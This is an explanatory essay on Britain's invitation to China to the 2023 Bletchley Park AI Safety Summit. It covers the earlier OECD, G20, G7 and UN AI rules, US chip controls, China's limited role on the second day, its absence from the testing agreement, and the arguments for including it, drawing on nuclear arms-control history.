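# China's invitation to the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit: the dispute over including it and what followed

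## Who made international AI rules before the summit

The AI Safety Summit, the first of its kind, brought together governments, companies and researchers to discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Britain hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country's wartime codebreaking centre. The British government invited China, although some allied governments were hesitant and members of the governing Conservative Party objected. On the first day, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared concern about the most advanced systems. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China agreed on testing new models. China has also stayed outside the network of government testing bodies that followed. The dispute over the invitation raised an old diplomatic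 question about whether a few similar governments should write the rules first or everyone the rules concern should write them together.

The summit was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and narrow systems that could do comparable harm. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions on almost anything. The best known in 2023 was GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released that March. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as designing biological molecules. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) identifies two worries about frontier AI in the Declaration. People might misuse it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or it might cause unintended harm because nobody fully understands or controls it.

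The Declaration is non-binding, so governments that endorsed it are listed as agreeing with it but took on no legal duty. There was no treaty to sign, although newspapers often wrote that countries "signed" at Bletchley. Endorsement can still matter politically. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, treats its own non-binding recommendations as political commitments that governments should do their best to carry out. In the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), member governments also told a standing committee to report on how countries were applying it. The Bletchley Declaration had no such committee.

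An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models and researches their risks. Its staff might test whether a model can help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes within days of the summit, so governments writing AI rules before then worked without them.

### Clubs and universal forums

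A club here means a forum whose members choose who joins, such as the OECD or the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. A universal forum is open to every state, and the United Nations is the main example. Club members tend to be similar, so they have fewer differences to settle and less to fear from sharing information. A universal forum includes more of the countries that cause a problem or suffer from it, and outsiders find it harder to dismiss its rules as somebody else's.

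Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for this trade-off in the history of other treaties. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The comparison is rough because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property, but they covered so much partly because so many countries wanted something from them.

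Including more countries can also weaken an agreement's content. Cihon and colleagues point to the 2015 Paris climate agreement, whose negotiators limited legal obligations so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. The United States still left for a time. The researchers expect broad negotiations over AI to be difficult because a few states have far more at stake in the technology than the rest, and companies know more about it than governments do.

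The argument for including more countries starts from the same concentration. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that rules on global risks may have to apply to all countries, especially those whose companies work at the frontier. A group that excludes one of these countries can agree quickly but leave much of the risk uncovered. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) presents the further argument that decisions made at a summit modelled on the UN would carry weight across the international community.

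Very few countries had companies near the frontier of AI in 2023, so a small meeting could have included nearly all of them. China was one of those countries, so that meeting could not have been limited to like-minded governments, even though small groups and like-minded ones usually go together in this debate.

The Bletchley summit is therefore hard to classify. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions for breadth of membership, from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. The G7's work on AI scored 0.30, the OECD principles 0.50 and Bletchley 0.60, which made it the broadest of the arrangements they class as clubs. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) instead lists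 the AI summits under open membership. Both classifications are reasonable, because the host chose the guests but no treaty or test of shared values determined in advance who could be invited.

### The OECD and G20 principles

The OECD's governments adopted their recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental standard for AI, on 22 May 2019. Section 1 contains five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI systems. They include making the systems robust and secure, being accountable for how the systems work, and respecting the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Section 2 contains five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation.

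China is not a member of the OECD and did not adhere to the recommendation. By December 2023, all 38 members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered, according to a 2024 OECD report. The recommendation includes an invitation to other countries to adhere, but a country that did so later was accepting a text that others had written.

The principles reached China through the G20, a group of large economies that does include China. Japan chaired the G20 in 2019 and put AI on the agenda for the first time. As ministers gathered that June, The Japan Times (2019) pointed out that China and Russia were taking part in the talks without having signed up to the OECD text. All the G20 members were at the meeting, and the ministers attached a set of "G20 AI Principles" to their statement. These took both sections from the OECD text and added an opening sentence in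 which the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1 and "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2. In diplomatic usage, to take note of a text is to acknowledge it without approving it.

China's position differed from one document to the next. As a G20 member, it supported the five principles, including the line on human rights and democratic values, in a non-binding text. It only acknowledged the advice to governments, which includes a call to work together in the OECD. It had made no commitment to the OECD's own recommendation. G20 digital ministers later extended their support to both the principles and the advice, adding that each country would advance the principles in line with its national priorities.

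The G20's leaders reaffirmed the principles in New Delhi in September 2023, less than two months before Bletchley. Their declaration also lists matters that governments must address, including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. The Bletchley Declaration contains nearly the same list. Christodorescu and colleagues trace all of its general concerns, except manipulated or deceptive content, to earlier international texts, and consider the passages on frontier AI to be what set it apart. China's agreement at Bletchley that AI should be fair and transparent was therefore not new, and any new agreement that the invitation won from China would have been on frontier risk.

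### The G7's code of conduct

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its work. In May 2023, as Reuters reported, these governments began talks on advanced AI called the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, the G7's leaders (2023) welcomed the resulting guiding principles and code of conduct for developers. They listed the rule of law and democratic values among the things to protect, and said they looked forward to the British summit.

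The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Developers should test their models at several points before release, using both their own testers and outside ones. The tests should cover whether a model makes it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether it can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and whether it can copy itself or train other models. Developers should publish what their models can and cannot do. They should guard the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Other actions concern labelling AI-made content and reporting incidents.

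The G7 governments and the EU had produced the code in about five months, and it was more practical than anything the G20 had agreed. Christodorescu and colleagues highlight how specific it is about who should do what, and quote a promise the American AI company Anthropic made weeks later that the code would inform its work. But the code is voluntary, each country may apply it in its own way, and the governments promised only to develop tools for monitoring it. It also had no standing with China, which had taken no part in writing it. The G7 sought to widen the code's reach by recruiting supporters afterwards, and Natorski counts 54 states and the EU in the Friends Group that formed around the process in 2024.

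### The United Nations had barely begun

The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Natorski calls it the first universal instrument on regulating the technology, and says that Russia and Iran, which wanted to leave regulation to each state, resisted it in the negotiations. The recommendation came closer than any other text to including every country, and China agreed to it. The United States, whose companies led the field, was only an observer at UNESCO at the time and did not join the agreement.

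Work on AI at UN headquarters in New York was just starting. The Secretary-General convened an advisory body on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and did not represent their governments. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, after the summit. The United States initiated the one on AI for sustainable development, and China initiated the one on helping countries with less AI capacity.

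*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN advisory body's report, counted the countries taking part in seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. The seven G7 countries were in all of them, while 118 of 193 countries were in none. Because the seven initiatives include the Bletchley Declaration and a ministerial statement from the next summit, in Seoul, at least 118 countries must have been left out on the eve of Bletchley.

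### China's place in AI in 2023

Unlike most countries outside the clubs, China had frontier developers or was close to having them. The most capable models of 2023 were American, but Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese companies released their own large language models that year, and no third country had an industry of similar size. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the United States and China as the two leading countries in AI development, and few people would have named a different pair in 2023.

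China also had more experience regulating AI than most of the governments at Bletchley. Christodorescu and colleagues call it an often overlooked first mover. China adopted rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, for deepfakes in 2022, and for generative AI in July 2023, five months before EU negotiators reached political agreement on their AI Act. The July rules required companies to assess the security of their services and take responsibility for what their models produced. The government had dropped some of the strictest demands in its draft, and it exempted research and other non-public uses.

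These rules were mainly meant to control what people read and watch. They required providers to keep their models from producing material the Communist Party forbids. Chinese officials therefore had experience making AI companies obey, but mostly not on the dangers Britain had chosen as the summit's subject, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen.

Meanwhile the United States was trying to slow China's progress in AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, designed the best ones. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It also restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without permission. The limit on AI chips was based on both how fast a chip computes and how fast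 it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which kept much of the computing power but stayed under the limit by exchanging data more slowly.

On 17 October 2023 the department closed that gap by replacing the data-exchange test with new limits on computing performance, which also covered the A800 and H800. It extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. American officials justified the controls by saying that China's armed forces could use the chips. The controls had much the same effect on civilian developers, who train their models on the same hardware. On 18 October China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of its principles for governing AI worldwide.

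The summit opened two weeks later. Britain, a close American ally and a member of both the G7 and the OECD, had invited China, the country those controls were meant to hold back. What were the benefits and drawbacks of including China in a selective meeting?

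## How Britain invited China and limited its part

Britain announced the summit on 7 June 2023 without saying whether China would attend. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned "key countries", technology companies and researchers, but included no guest list. Much of the wording suited a meeting of allies. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was in Washington to see President Joe Biden, and planned to stress the importance of "likeminded allies" working together on AI. The summit would build on talks in the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly democratic governments. China belonged to none of the three. But the government also ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China.

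Sunak's spokesman told reporters the summit would gather "like-minded countries", according to the Manila Bulletin's *UK to host world's first AI summit* (2023). He also denied that Britain meant the summit as a counterweight to authoritarian uses of AI by countries such as China and Russia. The phrase "like-minded" later caused trouble because journalists could ask whether it covered China.

The guest list was unsettled through the summer. On 10 August the government named Jonathan Black, an official who had negotiated for Britain in the G7 and G20, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor, as Sunak's representatives for the summit. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) listed matters the government had not yet settled, including the date, the invitations and whether China could take part. On 23 August, ten weeks before the summit opened, the physicist Max Tegmark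 warned in The National (2023), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that holding it without China might make things worse.

Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a machine-written summary of a news report, names Japan, the United States and the European Union as allies that resisted China's attendance. According to the summary, Britain wanted a broad summit and was looking for a way to involve China without upsetting these allies. It might include Chinese officials in policy discussions but keep them away from the central diplomatic events.

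A summary of this kind is weak evidence of what governments said in private, and it does not show how hard any of them pushed. But the compromise it describes is close to what Britain did in November, which makes the account easier to believe. Even if the three did object, they all came to Bletchley and endorsed a text alongside China.

### The invitation and its terms

On 30 August, James Cleverly became the first British foreign secretary to visit China in five years. In Beijing, he said that isolating China would be a mistake. Formal preparations for the summit began the following week, when the UK government announced that Black and Clifford were opening discussions with other countries and some AI developers.

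Chinese state media objected to a partial invitation before Britain had publicly confirmed any invitation. On 18 September the state-owned newspaper China Daily published *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). The article also complained that "anti-China forces" in London were spoiling the progress Cleverly had made.

Cleverly confirmed the invitation the next day, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding a leading AI nation. The timing was awkward because news had recently emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, Britain's main law against spying (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*). The researcher said he was innocent.

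When reporters asked Sunak's spokesman whether China now counted as like-minded, he did not say that it did. He called China an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and said Britain should engage with it only when that served the British public. He also would not say whether the invitation was for President Xi Jinping, since each country could choose its own representative.

The invitation did not settle which parts of the summit China could attend. Hughes reported that Sunak's representatives were still working out with China and other countries how each would take part. Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor of the exchequer, said China would not join every part of the summit, and a press report in September suggested that Britain might bar it from the second day.

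Black and Clifford therefore had to negotiate with Beijing over both the terms of its attendance and a statement it could accept. The statement probably took more of their effort than the summit's timetable suggests. Britain published the Bletchley Declaration, agreed by 28 governments and the EU, on the first day, so officials must have settled most of the text before the delegates arrived. Because those talks were private, it is hard to tell how much of the agreement was the two men's work and how much China had been willing to accept from the start.

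The government made the summit's two-level structure public on 16 October. The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), described a first day of discussions among all the delegates. On the second day, Sunak would meet "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, reconvened her international counterparts to agree on next steps. The programme did not name the countries in either meeting, but Chinese officials could see from it that being invited to the summit did not guarantee a place in every meeting.

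The United States tightened its chip controls the day after the programme appeared, and China's attendance became less certain. On 26 October the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told BBC radio that China had accepted, but that ministers would wait to see who turned up, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Later that day Sunak confirmed the invitation in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) and defended it as part of any serious strategy for AI. He could not guarantee that a Chinese representative would come, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK PM Rishi Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI*.

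Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, had written to ask him to reconsider the invitation. Two days before the summit, *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, judged that China was keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute, particularly because of the new chip controls. Several G7 leaders were expected to miss the summit, so it would have been much less impressive if China had withdrawn too.

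The UK government's final list of attendees (the second document titled *AI Safety Summit*, 2023) included China and 26 other foreign governments. It also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. Baidu was not on the list, although its Ernie Bot was China's best-known rival to ChatGPT.

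### The first day

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. At the opening session on 1 November he shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, whose department had tightened the chip controls two weeks earlier.

Wu offered cooperation but also raised China's grievances. He told the session that Beijing was ready to do more to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). The Chinese delegation also wanted developing countries to have more representation in decisions about AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

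Wu also said that every nation had the right to develop and use AI, and he defended releasing models openly. Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, asked Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, about these remarks. He thought the remark about rights alluded to the American chip controls. He thought the defense of open release reflected China's interest in a practice that benefits Chinese developers, but that some people in the West had begun to question because open models are easier to misuse.

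The delegates then divided into roundtables. Four covered risks:

- the misuse of frontier AI, including for biological and cyber attacks
- sudden and unpredictable jumps in what models can do
- loss of human control over very advanced systems
- harm to society, such as election disruption, bias and crime

Another four covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do about those risks. These topics mattered most to the summit, and Britain discussed them on the day China openly attended. Britain therefore did not restrict the second day to keep Chinese officials from hearing about dangerous capabilities in general terms.

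China endorsed the Declaration that day with 27 other countries and the EU. The number matches the guest list plus Britain, the host. Sunak (2023) pointed out the next day, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, that every government that came had endorsed the text. China's presence had therefore not driven any of the others away. Some reports counted 29 countries, apparently because they included the EU as one.

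### Where Wu was on the second day

Sunak led two sessions on 2 November. The first was on international priorities for the next five years. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) listed the participants Britain expected there: the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. AI companies, academics and civil society groups were expected at the second, where the plan for testing was on the agenda.

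Britain described the governments at Sunak's meeting as a small group of "like-minded" representatives and did not list China among them. Wu was also missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. The news agency AFP explained, in a story carried by the South African broadcaster eNCA (*Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit*), that China had attended the first day but Britain had not invited it to the more sensitive discussions on the second.

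China's science ministry contradicted this impression a day later. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), the ministry confirmed that Wu had attended what the agency called a top-level ministerial meeting on Thursday, the summit's second day. When reporters asked why he had not appeared in public, the ministry referred them to the British organisers. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. A journalist had already asked Sunak at his closing news conference why Britain had excluded China from the final day. Sunak did not answer directly, but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged.

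*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary published soon afterwards, went further than the ministry and said that Wu attended the closed "government leaders' meetings". Its authors thought his presence was necessary because of China's influence over AI development and over the use of AI outside Western democracies.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if Wu attended Donelan's meeting of ministers and not Sunak's meeting of leaders. The two meetings were scheduled in parallel, so he could have been at Bletchley Park for official talks without joining the like-minded governments' meeting. Both AFP's report that Britain had kept China out of the sensitive sessions and the ministry's account that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting would then be correct.

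Two other points support this explanation. Reuters suggested that protocol might have kept Wu out of the public events because he was junior to the others at the senior meeting, who included the American vice president and the president of the European Commission. A vice minister for science would also be a more natural guest of the technology secretary.

The other evidence is an agreement that China joined on the second day. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants agreed on 2 November to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and all the countries attending the summit welcomed it. The digital ministers committed to working on it together. Roundtable notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) show that one of Donelan's sessions that day covered the report and included a request for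 countries to nominate representatives to its advisory panel. If China agreed in person that day, it probably did so at this session.

None of this proves which room Wu was in. The British notes list the session chairs but not the participating countries, and the ministry's reply to Reuters was no more specific. The Reuters article also describes the ministerial meeting and Sunak's meeting as one event, which may be the source of the idea that Wu sat with the leaders.

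Britain had decided before the summit to keep some sessions closed to China. On the first day, Dowden told Bloomberg Television that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters mentioned speculation that Britain also wanted to present a united front. Leaving Wu out of the photograph would have helped Britain do that, and would have helped Sunak with the members of his party who had opposed the invitation.

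### Who agreed to test new models

Sunak's second session produced the testing statement. Britain issued it as a chair's statement, in which the host writes up the outcome in its own name. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also names the EU and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

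The statement does not name China or any Chinese company, although Alibaba and Tencent had been on the guest list. But it also leaves out seventeen other countries that attended the summit, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and New Zealand, several of which were on good terms with Britain and the United States. The statement named a small group of partners, and most of the summit's guests would have been outside that group even without any concern about China.

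The participants agreed that developers should rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after releasing them. They made developers responsible for running safety tests and fixing the problems they find. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that people outside the company also evaluate frontier models built in their countries. These outside tests should look for capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety, or seriously harm society.

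The governments also planned to spend money on their own testing staff and research. They would share test results with other countries where a company was going to release the model, as long as they could do so safely and securely. Four further promises concerned cooperation among themselves:

- developing best practices for testing
- exploring exchanges of skills and staff
- arranging joint research on the science of AI safety
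- working towards shared testing methods and, eventually, shared standards

Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have a process ready for evaluating the next generation of models, including those that companies would release in 2024.

Sunak called this a landmark agreement, but the commitments were cautious. Governments said they "plan" to cooperate and "recognise" a role in outside testing. They would do so under their own laws and "depending on their circumstances". The statement does not specify which tests a model must take, what result would count as too dangerous, or what happens if a company releases the model anyway. According to the UK government's summary of the whole summit, the companies also agreed to support independent testing of their next models, again with no penalty for failing to.

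Governments accepted responsibility for models developed within their own borders. Since China was outside the group, no government in it agreed to arrange tests of Alibaba's or Baidu's models before their release. Countries where companies deploy a model remained responsible for protecting their citizens, so they could still examine a Chinese model that reached them, but without any agreed help from China.

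Some accounts at the time wrongly counted China among the governments that had agreed to testing. The UK government's press release from the summit's last day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, said that "countries and companies developing frontier AI" had agreed on the plan. China was developing frontier AI and was at the summit, so a reader could reasonably assume that it was included. The release also included supportive comments from eight governments or their ministers and from the European Commission's president, but none from China.

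The more careful British documents distinguish between the two agreements. According to the summit summary, "a number of countries" agreed to testing, while all the countries present backed the science report. In his closing speech, Sunak likewise credited the Declaration to every nation at the summit and the testing agreement to "like-minded governments" and AI companies.

It is less clear whether China rejected the testing plan or never had the chance to accept it. More likely, Britain designed the agreement for a group without China. It had planned a smaller meeting since at least mid-October, and Dowden had said in advance that China might not belong in some sessions. However, Reuters wrote that China "did not back" the agreement, and the science ministry would not explain why, which could suggest a refusal.

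### What each level of participation gave China

China took part in the summit on three levels. In the public sessions it had the same standing as the other governments. Wu spoke from the main stage, and China's name appeared beside that of the United States under the Declaration. The British summary listed China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier, among the international efforts that participants had raised. China could expect similar recognition at the next summits, which South Korea and France had agreed to host.

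The science report gave China a more practical, though limited, role. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead the writing, advised by an expert panel. Sunak had modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Each country at the summit could nominate an expert, so a Chinese member could comment on the evidence that later summits would use. The panel had no authority over policy, and its members would not need access to any company's unreleased models.

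China gained almost nothing from the testing agreement. It had no part in the staff exchanges, joint research or work on common methods, so it could not influence how the first government testers judged whether a model was dangerous. The participants promised to share results with countries where a model was in use, but this was worth little to Beijing because OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their models in China. The participants also said they would look to work with more countries, and especially to help developing ones build the ability to test, but they did not say how a country could join or whether China would be welcome.

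## The case for inviting China

Supporters of the invitation made four main arguments: harm from AI crosses borders, countries keep rules they helped to write, no other forum was likely to include China soon, and rivals can cooperate against a danger they share. British ministers relied mostly on the first, and researchers outside government supplied most of the rest. The arguments depend on different facts, and some are better reasons than others for having China at Bletchley Park in 2023.

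### Harm that crosses borders

Cleverly's argument that Britain could not protect its public while excluding a leading AI nation became the government's standard reply. When a member of Parliament asked how the invitation might affect national security, the science department repeated his words in a written answer on 17 October (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023). It added that the risks of frontier AI were "inherently international in nature". Sunak made the same point nine days later, saying that "AI does not respect borders".

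The department's examples were biological attacks and cyberattacks. A criminal can attack a computer network from another country, and a disease can spread from wherever someone releases it. If a company publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can copy the model and try to remove its safeguards. Even perfect regulation of British developers would not stop someone from using a Chinese model to attack Britain.

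This is a good reason to want China to accept limits on its models eventually, but a weaker reason to want Chinese officials at a meeting in November 2023, because Chinese models were then behind. Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's technology at George Washington University, told Henshall and Gordon that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Baidu's Ernie Bot even on prompts written in Chinese. The most dangerous models of the next year or so were likely to be American, and governments could arrange to test those without asking the Chinese government. Attending the summit also did not limit what Chinese companies could build.

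The gap might not have lasted. Ding noted that Chinese companies were investing heavily to catch up, and international rules can take years to negotiate. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, gave another reason for starting early, telling City A.M. (*UK minister*) that it "would not be safe" to have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world. If two countries test for different dangers, neither can rely on the other's results. But that is mainly a reason to include China in the work on testing, which Britain did not do.

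Sunak's claim was more modest than Cleverly's. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" the leading AI powers, which would be true even if the attempt failed. He was more confident in his closing speech on 2 November. He said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought Britain could never reach an agreement with it, and concluded, "Both were wrong." The Declaration showed that agreement was possible, but opponents of the invitation could still think the agreement's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

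### A hand in writing the rules

After Britain announced the summit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held a small workshop on its aims. The government was not involved, and participants spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed to them. Garfinkel and Heim reported in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that several participants wanted China to attend, although one disagreed.

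They thought China would be more likely to adopt an international framework if it could legitimately see itself as a "co-creator", and more inclined to reject principles that Western governments had begun to write without it. The workshop account also describes a "plasticity" in Chinese policy that might soon disappear as China wrote its own rules for advanced AI and took public positions it would then have to defend. There were some signs of openness, such as prominent Chinese academics signing a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

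China's record on nuclear treaties is a test of the co-creation argument, because China joined one treaty that others had written and helped to negotiate another. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, China saw it as a conspiracy by the two superpowers, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, an article from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. China joined anyway in 1992. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, connect that decision to China's efforts to repair its image after violently suppressing the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

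China's accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a country can accept rules it did not write and had attacked for years. But China took 24 years to join, and membership required little of it because it could keep its nuclear weapons.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty required more of China, which took part in the negotiations from 1994 to 1996. Gill and Medeiros write that by signing it, China agreed for the first time in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. This fits the idea that countries accept more when they help to write the rules, but Gill and Medeiros attribute much of China's decision to outside pressure. Japan had frozen grants to China over its nuclear tests, Central Asian neighbours had protested, and by early 1996 China was the only country still testing. It signed despite deep reservations among its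 military scientists. China faced no comparable pressure over AI safety in 2023.

Countries may also keep rules they helped write because the rules are weak. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the governments would have done anyway. In one of their examples, a plan to protect the Mediterranean, members reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping. If China helped write AI rules and then kept them, it would be hard to know whether taking part had made China more committed or the rules less demanding.

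The warning about plasticity now looks exaggerated. In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets long-term economic and social policy, emphasised the need for a body to regulate AI safety (Singer, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, 2024). China was still deciding on basic institutions eight months after Bletchley, so foreign governments still had a chance to influence it.

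### A chance that might not return

Several people at the GovAI workshop thought the summit might be the only chance to include China in productive talks on governing AI. They expected the OECD, the G7 and any meeting initiated by the United States to exclude China by default, and thought the UN would include China but might struggle to make progress. This was a fair description of the OECD, the G7 and the UN in 2023. Garfinkel and Heim did not discuss the G20, which had already agreed on AI principles with China, though only very general ones.

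The prediction about the United States soon proved wrong. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists the contacts that followed. Biden and Xi discussed AI when they met later in November 2023, and their governments held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. There were therefore other chances to talk to China about AI after Bletchley, but the summit allowed smaller countries to take part and the host to put independent scientists in the same room, which talks between two governments could not.

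A better version of the argument is that the first summit was likely to set the pattern for later ones. If Britain had left China out, South Korea or France would have had to invite it into a process that others had already designed. For this reason, Garfinkel and Heim thought involving China later might achieve much less. But this again assumes that countries prefer rules they helped to write, so it is not really a separate reason for inviting China.

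In August 2023 the Labour MP Darren Jones told UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, that the most advanced AI nations should form a club similar to the G7 and invite China to join. He thought an international regulator with enforcement powers was unlikely, because the Americans would not let one give orders to their companies. Members of the club would qualify by their AI capability, whatever their political system, and could keep meeting after the summit, so China's participation would depend less on one host's invitation. Britain did not propose anything so permanent.

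### Cooperation between rivals

The United States had tightened its chip controls two weeks before the summit, so it was reasonable to ask whether the two countries could cooperate at all. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought they could work together on a common interest without first settling their other disputes. He told Henshall and Gordon that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having good relations.

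Cold War history mostly supports the case for inviting China. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, an article in War on the Rocks by the arms control scholars William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, describes how the Soviet Union discovered in 1977 that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear weapon. Moscow told Washington, at the risk of exposing a spy. The United States and its allies then put pressure on South Africa, which stopped preparing for the test but later built six bombs. Personal contact also helped. A Soviet and an American negotiator who had come to trust each other settled the scope of international inspections during a hike near Geneva. These examples suggest that early meetings can be useful even when they produce only a vague statement.

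But the superpowers were cooperating to stop other countries from getting weapons that both already had. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s checks on the treaty reflect this. Each country without nuclear weapons must declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful programmes, and the agency's inspectors measure it and take samples. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that inspectors typically come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The aim is to notice missing material before a government can finish making a bomb. Inspectors also make random visits, sometimes with only 24 hours' notice.

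IAEA inspectors once concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, which let Iraq nearly make nuclear weapons at secret sites in the early 1990s. Governments responded by negotiating an additional protocol that gives the agency access to more places, although some countries have not accepted it. The agency still relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites.

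The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China, do not have to accept these inspections. They instead volunteer a list of sites from which the agency may choose, as Liou explains in the IAEA article *Legally bound*. The superpowers could therefore support non-proliferation without letting anyone inspect their own arsenals.

The United States and the Soviet Union needed different arrangements to limit their own weapons. They used satellites to check each other's compliance with the first agreements, in the 1970s. Under later treaties, such as the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, they also told each other how many weapons they had and where, and sent inspectors to check. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit frontier AI. Like START,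 such an agreement would require the leading powers to restrict themselves.

Trager's analogy therefore works best for keeping dangerous AI away from third parties, such as terrorists. The United States and China both want that, and each could do much of it at home. However, Wu's defence of open release at Bletchley suggested they might disagree on how freely companies should share their models. The United States and the Soviet Union had been closer on nuclear exports. Potter and Bidgood quote an American official from the 1970s who said Soviet policy was at least as restrictive as American policy in every area of exports.

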